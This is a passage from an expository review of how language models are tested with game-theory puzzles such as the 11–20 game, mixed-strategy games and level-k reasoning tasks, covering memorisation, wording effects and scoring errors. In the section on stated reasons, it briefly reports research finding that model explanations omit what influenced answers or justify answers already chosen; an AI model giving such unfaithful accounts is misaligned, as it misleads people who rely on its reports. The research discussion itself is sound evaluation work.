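where the first term is the most the first player could earn against q, and the second is the least the other player could hold her to if she plays p. The gain is zero only in equilibrium. Take this example, which shows the first player's payoffs:

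| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium, the first player picks Top 60 percent of the time, the second picks Left half the time, and the first player earns 1 on average. Suppose a model gives the right odds for the second player but has the first always pick Top. The second player could then switch to Right and push the first player's payoff down to −1, so the players' combined gain from switching is 2. Nie and colleagues counted an answer as a success if this gain was below a fifth of the range of payoffs. The threshold here is 1.2, so this answer would fail.

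Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, attempted 50 games of each size. It had four attempts at each game, and the best one counted.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Model with three solved examples in the prompt | 10% | 2% | 0% | not run |
| Equal odds for every option | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Always the option with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
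| Model trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |

Nie and colleagues say that the model without extra training plays textbook games perfectly, and conclude that it must be recalling their solutions. But they don't give results for individual textbook games, and those games may differ from their own test in more than familiarity. A question about a textbook game often asks for one action, while their test asks for two lists of probabilities in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, followed the format in only 8 percent of its answers, and they don't treat its near-zero score as a measure of its reasoning.

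The smaller model's failure is still informative, because a simple cautious rule did much better. Training also greatly improved performance on games bigger than any in the training set, which recall can't explain. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns, the trained model's scores hardly changed. But most of the experiments used one small model, so they aren't evidence that leading models of 2026 would fail.

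The results also don't show that models need a familiar story to find an equilibrium. In *GT-HarmBench*, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium in 490 prisoner's dilemmas that showed only the payoffs. These games are much easier than Nie and colleagues' because one option is better whatever the other player does. The models may also have recognised the pattern of payoffs.

### Payoffs that make the old answer wrong

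A model cannot solve random games by recalling known answers. A stricter test uses a game that resembles a known one but has a different solution, so a model that relies on memory gives a predictable wrong answer.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the prisoner's dilemma and rock–paper–scissors in this way. It tested six models, including DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The models played 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or 24 of rock–paper–scissors against copies of themselves and against simple programs.

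In one version of rock–paper–scissors, they changed only the labels, so that scissors beat rock and rock beat paper. In another, they tripled the points at stake when rock met paper. The usual solution, playing each action a third of the time, is then wrong. In the new equilibrium, a player picks scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each. At these odds every action averages zero:

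- Rock: 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0
- Paper: 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0

This is a good trap, because scissors becomes the most common choice even though it isn't involved in the result that changed.

Models had more trouble with the new payoffs than with the new labels. The stronger models adapted better, but many still chose each move about equally often. Against an opponent who always picks paper, that strategy loses an average of two thirds of a point per round, or 16 points over 24 rounds. Two copies of a model that use it against each other average zero, as they would in equilibrium, so a researcher has to look at the choices as well as the points.

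Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma to those of the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperative partner. Many models cooperated more, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often remained cautious. When only the labels changed, the stronger models again played much as before, but Mistral Large became less consistent.

The stag hunt is a weaker test of memory because it is also a textbook game, and a model might have memorised its solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had also already cooperated in every round against copies of themselves in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation in the stag hunt would not show that they had responded to the new payoffs.

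### A different number for every level

Zhang and Sarkar applied the two strongest defences to the 11–20 game in August 2026. They also wanted each number to reveal one level of reasoning. Their condition is that no two levels up to some maximum K may choose the same action:

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K.

They give a negotiation game as an example of a game that fails to separate the levels. Two players each claim part of a pool of items, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool. With a pool of 10, suppose a level-0 player claims 7. A level-1 player then claims the remaining 3, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of 3, claims 7. A claim of 7 could therefore come from level 0 or level 2.

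The original 11–20 game already meets the condition up to level 9. Zhang and Sarkar changed it for another reason, to make the published answer wrong. In their version, players choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. They get 24 more for choosing two less than the opponent, but only 8 more for choosing one less. Against an opponent who chooses 70, the remembered rule of undercutting by one earns 77 points, while undercutting by two earns 92. Level 0 is 70, level 1 is 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

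Because each level subtracts two, a model can still calculate level 8 as 70 − 16 without reasoning about any of the players in between. Zhang and Sarkar designed another game to detect this shortcut.

### The five-player ring

Five players sit in a circle. Each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player earns 10 extra points for choosing a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 extra points for choosing one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A player at a given level of reasoning expects both neighbours to be one level below.

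Suppose that a player expects both neighbours to choose c. She has three options worth considering:

- c − 3, which pays c + 7 with the larger bonus
- c + 7, which pays c + 10 with the smaller bonus, if c is 13 or less
- 20, which pays 20 without a bonus

When c is 14 or more, she can't go up by 7, so she goes down by 3. When c is 11, 12 or 13, going up by 7 pays most. Starting from 20, this gives:

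| Level | Expects neighbours to choose | Chooses | Payoff if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

A model that keeps subtracting 3 would choose 8 at level 4, where the correct answer is 18. The answers for levels 0 to 9 are all different, but level 10 returns to 20, so Zhang and Sarkar left it out of the ring results.

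They also used an all-pay auction and a Nash demand game. In the auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12 and pay their bids even if they lose. A level-0 player bids 0, and each higher level bids one more. In the demand game, two players claim parts of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80 percent of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player claims 20, and each higher level claims one less until the claim reaches 11. The next level claims 9.

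### Told the level, or shown past play

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models in two ways. In the first, the prompt described the opponent's level, for example by stating that the opponent was Level 5, that each level best-responds to the one below, and how Level 0 behaves. The correct answer was one level above the opponent. In the second, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices.

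The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models were told the opponent's level and then when they were shown past play. Each model answered 20 times for each level.

| Model | 50–70 game | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
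| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

Three of the models were right most of the time when told the level, even in the ring. They can't have got these answers from the published 11–20 results, and subtracting 3 each time would have given wrong answers in the ring from level 4 on.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but 91 to 100 percent of its answers were within one level of the correct one. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one level short. Zhang and Sarkar attributed this to taking too few steps rather than to mistakes within a step. The errors begin where the prompt switches from describing the opponent in words to naming a level, so the model may have played at the named level instead of one above it. It scored better in the 50–70 game when shown past play, which fits this explanation.

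Telling a model which level to use tests whether it can carry out a given number of steps, not how many it would take on its own. A person who can count down from 70 by twos as many times as instructed might still choose 68 when given only the rules. Zhang and Sarkar didn't run the games with only the rules, so their results can't be compared with the default play of GPT-4 or the Tel Aviv students.

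The second condition comes closer to testing what models do unprompted, because nothing in it suggested that the opponent might be reasoning about the model. DeepSeek v4 Pro still described the opponent that way in 66 percent of its written reasoning, compared with 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much less accurate when they have to infer the opponent's level from past play, but their scoring makes this doubtful. They added random variation to the opponent's past choices, much as Goeree and colleagues' model does. In the least noisy setting, which the results above use, they made each action's probability proportional to e^(10 × payoff), with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But they scored answers as if the opponent always made its most likely choice, and the best reply to an opponent whose choices vary can be different.

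In the auction against a level-3 opponent, whose most likely bid is 3, the answer scored as correct is 4. But by the paper's formula, this opponent bids 3 only 63 percent of the time and bids 4 another 23 percent. A model that bids 5 is therefore marked wrong even though that bid earns 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.0 for a bid of 4.

The same calculation for every level shows how often the scored answer is also the one that pays most:

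| Game | Levels at which the scored answer pays most | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 game | 8 of 10 | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring | 4 of 9 | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 1 of 10 | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 0 of 10 | 0.5–2.5% |

The reported accuracy follows the same order. In the auction, a player who always made the best-paying bid would be exactly one level off at eight of the ten levels, and 77.5 to 89.5 percent of the models' answers were within one level. The scoring therefore at least partly explains the low scores in the auction and the demand game, which may even reflect good play.

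In the 50–70 game, Zhang and Sarkar treat the common answer of 70 as a return to level 0. Against the deepest opponent, whose most likely choice is 52, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, and the answer scored as correct was 50. But this opponent chooses 52 about 76 percent of the time, so choosing 50 earns 68.3 points on average, while choosing 70 always earns 70.

### What novelty costs

Nobody has published human choices for the 50–70 game or the ring. Zhang and Sarkar want to know whether models have a limit like people's, but without human players they can't say whether a model reasons further than people in these games. The Tel Aviv data can't be used instead, because even Arad and Rubinstein's small changes to the rules moved the most common request from 17 to 19.

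Researchers can collect new human data, as Manning and Horton did for hundreds of games. This costs money, and the results may enter training data once published, so models must play before then, and later models need new games. Generating games from a formula is cheaper, though *GIFT* suggests that developers can also train models on games generated from that formula.

A new game is also usually harder to understand. The 11–20 game has one bonus and one opponent, while the ring has two bonuses and four other players, two of whom matter directly. A wrong answer in the ring may come from confusing left and right. Comprehension questions and a control that separates difficulty from length can help detect this. Nie and colleagues added irrelevant text to 3×3 games until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games. The success rate was still 83 percent, compared with 7 percent for real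 12×12 games, so length alone didn't cause the failures.

The new game may also measure caution rather than depth of reasoning. In the ring, a level-3 player gives up a certain 20 to choose 11 and hope for a bonus of 10. This does better on average only if the chance that her left neighbour chooses 14 is above 90 percent. In the original 11–20 game, a level-3 player does better than a certain 20 on average if the chance that the other player requests 18 is above 15 percent. If people or models played the ring with only the rules, many might choose 20 out of caution, and a researcher would classify them as level 0. The ring works when the prompt states what the neighbours will do, but it would be a poor way to measure how far a player reasons unprompted.

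## How well do simple games detect unreliable behaviour?

A wrong answer in the five-player ring is hard to interpret because the game has so many parts. The original 11–20 game is simpler, and Gao and colleagues argue that a model that fails at it may also fail at harder tasks. Simple games expose some faults quickly and with little effort. But a surprising answer isn't always a fault, and a player's level of reasoning in one game is a poor predictor of their level in another.

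### The case for a simple test

When a game's rules are short, a bad answer has few explanations besides poor reasoning. In the 11–20 game, a model doesn't have to remember earlier rounds, look anything up or use software, and a researcher can work out by hand how much each request pays against every other.

More elaborate experiments can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier results from 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the researchers' software silently filled in a fixed move. In a bluffing game, it filled in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded empty replies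 as betrayals, so cooperation appeared to fall to 76 percent, although it stayed at around 90 percent among real replies. In an auction, it filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that hadn't answered appeared to play perfectly.

The researchers also found that their written description of the bluffing game had different payoffs from the game the models had played. Under the described payoffs, players with low numbers should bluff 34 percent of the time, but in an equilibrium of the actual game, they bluff two thirds of the time.

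Missing answers could spoil an 11–20 experiment too. If the software recorded each one as 20, the model would look like a level-0 player. But a researcher can find this problem by reading a handful of replies, and a mistake in the payoffs is easier to notice when the rules are only five sentences long.

Simple games are also cheap to repeat. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 in fees for all their games, many of which lasted ten rounds or more, and a single round with a one-number answer costs much less. If a fault occurs independently in a share f of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

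1 − (1 − f)^n.

For a fault in 1 percent of runs, 100 runs give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent.

| Fault occurs in | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of runs | 18% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% of runs | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

By the same formula, a fault that never appears in n runs probably has a true rate below 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). GPT-4 requested 19 in all 1,000 of Gao and colleagues' runs, so it would probably give a different answer to that prompt less than 0.3 percent of the time.

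Repeating a prompt reveals faults that occur at random, but not those that depend on something the researcher has kept the same, such as the language of the prompt. GPT-4 requests 20 when the rules are in Chinese, which no number of English runs would have revealed.

### Which surprising answers are faults?

Gao and colleagues describe models that misread the rules, change their answers when only the wording changes, ignore changes to the rules, and play differently from people. They treat all four behaviours as reasons for caution about using models in place of people, but the behaviours have different implications for whether a model is reliable.

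Misreading the rules is a fault for any purpose, even if it happens to produce a good request, because the model is then playing a different game from the one in the prompt.

Systematically giving different answers to equivalent prompts is also a fault. Variation between runs of one prompt isn't enough to show this, since equilibrium play in the 11–20 game requires randomising. Equivalence is also hard to establish, because prompts with the same payoffs can still give a player different information about the opponent or about how to play. A model that reads the rules in Chinese might reasonably expect a Chinese opponent, and "you are a rational player" is arguably an instruction about how to play.

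Ignoring a change in the rules is a fault only if the change should affect the answer. GPT-4 kept requesting 19 in the cycle and costless versions, where 18 would have earned more against the Tel Aviv students. But 19 is the best response to 20 in every version, so there is no reason to change the request if the opponent is always expected to choose 20. A clearer test would cut the bonus to half a shekel. Requesting 20 would then pay the most whatever the opponent did, so requesting 19 would be a mistake under any belief about the opponent.

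People fail tests of this kind too. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Overall behaviour didn't change significantly, and very few players picked the best choice.

A model that plays differently from people is a poor surrogate for them, but the difference isn't a fault in itself. A model that always requested 17, for example, would play quite unlike the Tel Aviv students as a group and earn more than they did.

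### Language, role and date

Gao and colleagues translated the rules into three languages. In separate runs, they kept the English rules and told the models they were human or rational players. The table gives the average requests from early 2024.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 19.00 | 15.51 |
| Chinese | 19.99 | 17.51 |
| Spanish | 19.15 | 15.11 |
| German | 19.01 | 18.09 |
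| English, human player | 19.00 | 15.27 |
| English, rational player | 19.00 | 15.26 |

Switching from English to Chinese moves GPT-4 from level 1 to level 0 in the level-k model, but changes its average payoff against the Tel Aviv students by only about 0.2 shekels. This is good evidence that language affects GPT-4's answer, but weak evidence that the effect would be harmful.

GPT-3.5's average rose by 2.6 shekels in German. The translation may be partly responsible, because the final question in the German prompt is how much money the player wants, while in English it is what amount the player would request. This can't explain the increase in Chinese, where the question is how much the player wants to request.

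Telling GPT-3.5 to play as a human or as a rational player barely changed its average request but made its requests much less varied. The standard deviation fell from 2.57 to 0.98 for the human role and 0.73 for the rational one. Telling it to play as a human therefore removed much of the variety that a group of people would show.

When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, GPT-4 still requested 19 every time. Claude 3 Sonnet switched from almost always requesting 20 to almost always requesting 19, so its average fell from 19.99 to 19.03. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its two sets of answers was 0.60, close to the maximum of 0.693.

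The model's response to the cycle version, which makes 20 more attractive, also reversed. Its average was 0.53 lower in the cycle version than in the basic one in April, but 0.81 higher in October. A researcher would have drawn opposite conclusions about the rule's effect on the model depending on the month.

The cause is unclear. Gao and colleagues warn about unannounced updates, but they list a version of the model identified by its date, which should stay fixed. When they added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", Claude 3 Sonnet averaged between 19.8 and 20 in both months. An update that changed how the model handles the game would probably have affected those prompts too. The model may have given 19 and 20 nearly equal probability, so that a small technical change could switch its answer from one to the other.

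The divergence of 0.37 that Gao and colleagues report between Claude 3 Opus's answers in the two months looks wrong. The model's average moved only from 19.01 to 19.06, and with the standard deviations they give (0.09 and 0.42), the divergence could be about 0.07 at most.

### Does wording still matter for newer models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that wording matters, though reasoning before answering often reduces the effect. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions for each of seven economic games, including the beauty contest. They gave each game's descriptions different stories but the same payoffs, then varied the game's numbers within each description and recorded the models' choices.

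They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's choice from those numbers alone. To test whether the wording mattered, they compared two versions of the formula on a new description, one fitted to other descriptions and one fitted to the new description itself. If wording made no difference, both versions should predict equally well. They measured the gap with total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap.

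| Game | Average distance, four models |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | 0.20 |
| Games with two options per player | 0.20 |
| Contributing to a shared pot | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trusting a partner with money | 0.53 |

Wording mattered most in the games about sharing and cooperation, where a story can make fairness seem more or less relevant. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the distance by 80 percent in the games with two options per player, but by only 5 percent in the beauty contest. The same instruction increased the distance by 21 percent in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.129 in the beauty contest, while the best of the other four models scored 0.161.

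A distance of 0.20 means that any score between 0 and 1 calculated from the predictions and choices could differ by at most 0.20 on average. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers changed. Some distance would remain even if wording had no effect, because the two formulas come from different samples. None of the five models was among the leading models of 2026.

Dong and colleagues argue that dependence on wording is a fault. If exactly one strategy is best for the user for any given payoffs, a model that always serves the user must choose that strategy however the game is described. The argument is valid, but its premise may not hold in the beauty contest, where the best guess depends on what the others guess. If a story makes the other players employees or students, a sensible player might expect different guesses from them.

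*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found much more stability in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When newer models reasoned first and the payoffs favoured one action, their choices varied significantly across 12 wordings in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. But stable play can still be poor. For 65 of 72 prompts in one role, Gemma 4 made the same choice in all 40 replies, and an opponent who knew this could win every time.

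The effect also varies between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high, which the other player can challenge. They described the game in three ways and counted how often players with a secret number of 3 or less announced a higher one. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 or 59 percent of the time under every description. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original description and about two thirds of the time under the other two.

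The three descriptions weren't perfectly equivalent, however. The original was the only one that used the word "bluff" and the only one that didn't show the range of permitted claims again each round. The first release of the paper wrongly reported that the new descriptions eliminated bluffing in both models, because the analysis counted missing data as zeros.

Wording can also change which model looks best. *MEMO* (2026) describes five nearly equivalent prompts for Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. One had a gladiator theme, another a spy mission and a third a casual, friendly tone. The rules were identical, but the models' ranking changed from one prompt to another.

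According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that play well in languages with plenty of training text may play badly in languages with little of it, for example by failing to coordinate to avoid a penalty.

### Do stated reasons match choices?

The number a model chooses rarely shows on its own that the model has misread the rules, so Gao and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave. Some were plainly wrong, such as GPT-3.5's claim that a request of 15 could bring the highest payoff. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes got the bonus rule backwards.

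Gao and colleagues also list reasons that are less clearly misunderstandings. GPT-3.5 justified requesting 16 by saying, correctly, that 36 shekels was the most it could get if the other player requested 17. GPT-4 said that by avoiding 20 it kept the other player from winning the bonus "at my expense". This is a poor argument, since neither player pays for the bonus, but the model may still have understood who wins it.

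Claude 3 Opus also defended 20 as fair, because both players would receive the same amount. Gao and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards harmless and fair behaviour. A player who wants equal payoffs can fully understand the game and still be classified as level 0 under the level-k model.

Gao and colleagues don't report how often each explanation occurred, so a mistaken one might appear in half of a model's runs or in very few. Since the models may have given the number before the reason, a wrong reason may also be a bad justification for a choice already made.

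Zhang and Sarkar found that the stated beliefs and choices of four models from 2026 mostly agreed. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's written reasoning without the final choice and extract the number the player expected from the opponent. They then checked whether the player's choice was one level above that number. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, beliefs and choices matched closely at every level from 1 to 10. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often stopped a level short, chose in line with its stated belief.

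The match was weaker when the models had to work out the opponent's strategy from past play. Against an opponent who doesn't reason about others, they predicted the opponent's choice correctly but went several steps further than necessary.

A model's choice can agree with its written reasoning without being caused by it. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier work, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which models' explanations omitted details that had affected their answers, or justified answers the models had already chosen. Zhang and Sarkar tested only whether the reasoning and the choice were consistent. A researcher could test for cause by changing the stated belief partway through the reasoning and checking whether the choice changes too.

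*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what models write with what researchers can read from the models' internal activity. It reports gaps between what models had observed, what they seemed to believe about the opponent and what they did. The accuracy of these beliefs hardly changed when the researchers swapped the action labels or reordered the prompt, so presentation alone doesn't explain the gap between observation and belief.

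### Do results carry over to other tasks?

A person who can't understand the 11–20 game will probably struggle with a complicated negotiation. This inference is less safe for models, because tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. Gao and colleagues cite research in which models solved difficult problems but failed easier versions of them. They present this as another sign of inconsistency, but it also weakens their argument that failure in a simple game predicts failure in harder tasks.

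Whether a failure in these games suggests problems in other tasks depends on the kind of failure. A model that misreads "exactly one shekel less" might also misread a condition in a contract, whereas a preference for 19 over 17 has no obvious counterpart elsewhere. Small error rates can also add up over a long task. If a model misreads 1 percent of instructions, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will misread at least one instruction in 63 percent of tasks that contain 100 instructions.

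Success in one game doesn't reliably predict success in another, either. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash passed Kader and Lee's comprehension tests for the beauty contest but not for the less familiar guessing game.

Their estimates also rank the models differently from game to game. o1-preview came first in all three, but Claude Sonnet 4 came second in the beauty contest and scored zero in the 11–20 game. Across the six models, the rank correlation between these two games is about 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With so few models, a correlation this size could easily be due to chance.

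Georganas and colleagues tested whether people's levels carry over from one game to another. Their subjects played four undercutting games, in which the aim resembles that of the 11–20 game, and six two-player guessing games. Individual levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families, and knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family didn't help predict which would in the other. Quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly didn't help either.

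In *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues found that only 27 percent of subjects had the same estimated level of reasoning in both families of games. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb for playing games and that different games bring out different ones.

Cooper and colleagues then looked for inconsistency within families of nearly identical games. Each subject made 20 choices, four in each of five families, as the researchers varied how much each player could earn. In three of the families, a level-1 player should react to changes in his own payoffs but not in his opponent's, because he expects his opponent to choose without thinking. A level-2 player should do the opposite, because he expects to face a level-1 player, who reacts to that player's own payoffs. Only about 20 percent of subjects clearly fitted either pattern within a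 given family, and almost nobody fitted the same pattern in all three.

The group as a whole was much more predictable. Choices in the 11–20 game closely resembled those in Tel Aviv, and a statistical model fitted to four families predicted the overall mix of choices in the fifth. This helps researchers predict how a population will behave, but it is less reassuring about a single language model, which is more like an individual player than a population.

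People may be inconsistent partly because their beliefs about their opponents change. In one experiment, people who played against computers they knew to be fully rational had more stable levels of reasoning across games than people who played against other people. Researchers could similarly tell a language model exactly how its opponent will play, to test whether its reasoning ability carries over between games when its expectations about the opponent are fixed.

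There is little evidence on other strategic skills. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported that models that were better at bluffing were worse at predicting how confident a partner would be, with a correlation of −0.95. After they removed invalid replies, only four models remained for this comparison, and the correlation was −0.36 (confidence interval −0.96 to 0.85), so the data are compatible with almost any relationship.

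Nobody seems to have published a study that tests the same models in the 11–20 game or the beauty contest and then in a richer task, such as a long negotiation. Whether games predict people's real behaviour is also an open question. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites a well-known example from the dictator game, where people are less generous when the rules also allow them to take money.

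### What a single number misses

The simplicity of these games can make their results hard to interpret, because each run produces one number and many kinds of reasoning can lead to it. A request of 20 could come from caution, fairness, a misreading or ten steps of reasoning. Written explanations help to distinguish these only if they are accurate.

Strong models also soon reach a ceiling. The best request against the Tel Aviv students is 17, so a model that can reason ten steps ahead can earn no more against them than one that can reason three. In the two-player beauty contest, o1-preview already chose 0 almost every time, which left later models almost no room to improve. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ceiling in games with two options per player. In games that players can solve by eliminating bad options, GPT-OSS stayed close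 to perfect however many steps were needed, while three other models did worse as the number of steps increased.

The models play once, aren't paid and don't meet the opponent again, so the games can't show how a model behaves when its choices have consequences. The players have no opportunity to deceive anyone because they don't exchange messages or have private information. A single choice also can't reveal faults that build up over a long task, such as losing track of a goal or failing to correct an early mistake.

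Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game measures a form of deception, but finding its equilibrium required software, and the game needed a long list of corrections. Richer games can reveal more kinds of bad behaviour, but they also give researchers more opportunities to make mistakes.

### Checks that make a result credible

Researchers should save every reply in full and report how many were empty, cut short or unreadable. They should leave those replies out of the analysis rather than replacing them with a default choice, and check whether they come mostly from particular models.

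Comprehension questions can help separate misunderstanding from poor strategy. But even 25 correct answers in a row, the number of repetitions Kader and Lee used, are consistent with an error rate of up to about 11 percent, so ruling out rarer mistakes takes more repetitions. The questions can also teach a player how to approach the game. Subjects in Georganas and colleagues' experiment fitted the level-k model much less often than subjects in an earlier experiment that had longer instructions and a test on best responses. Researchers should therefore ask the questions in separate runs from the game. An AI model, unlike a person, can answer them in one session and play in another with no memory of them.

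If wording affects a model's answers, 25 runs on each of 40 wordings are more informative than 1,000 runs on one. The wordings should include several languages, and a second translator should translate each version back into the original language. This check would have exposed the difference in the German question. Researchers should choose the wordings before seeing any results. Gao and colleagues warn that it is otherwise easy to adjust prompts and models until the desired result appears.

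Averages can hide large changes, so researchers should publish the full distribution of answers. GPT-3.5's average request in Chinese rose by only 0.35 shekels between April and October 2024, but the divergence between the two sets of answers was 0.31.

Gao and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, the date and whether the researcher used the chat website or the programming interface. Claude 3 Sonnet's switch from 20 to 19 suggests that a dated version name isn't enough, and that researchers should repeat at least part of the experiment some months later.

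They also recommend checking that a model's answers change when people's would and stay the same when people's would. That is the right standard for a model used as a stand-in for people. To test reliability, a researcher should instead make one change that alters the best answer whatever the model believes about its opponent, such as the half-shekel bonus, and another that leaves the best answer the same, such as renaming the currency. A model that always gives the same number would pass the second check but fail the first. A model that answers at random would also fail the first, even if its distribution of answers were stable.
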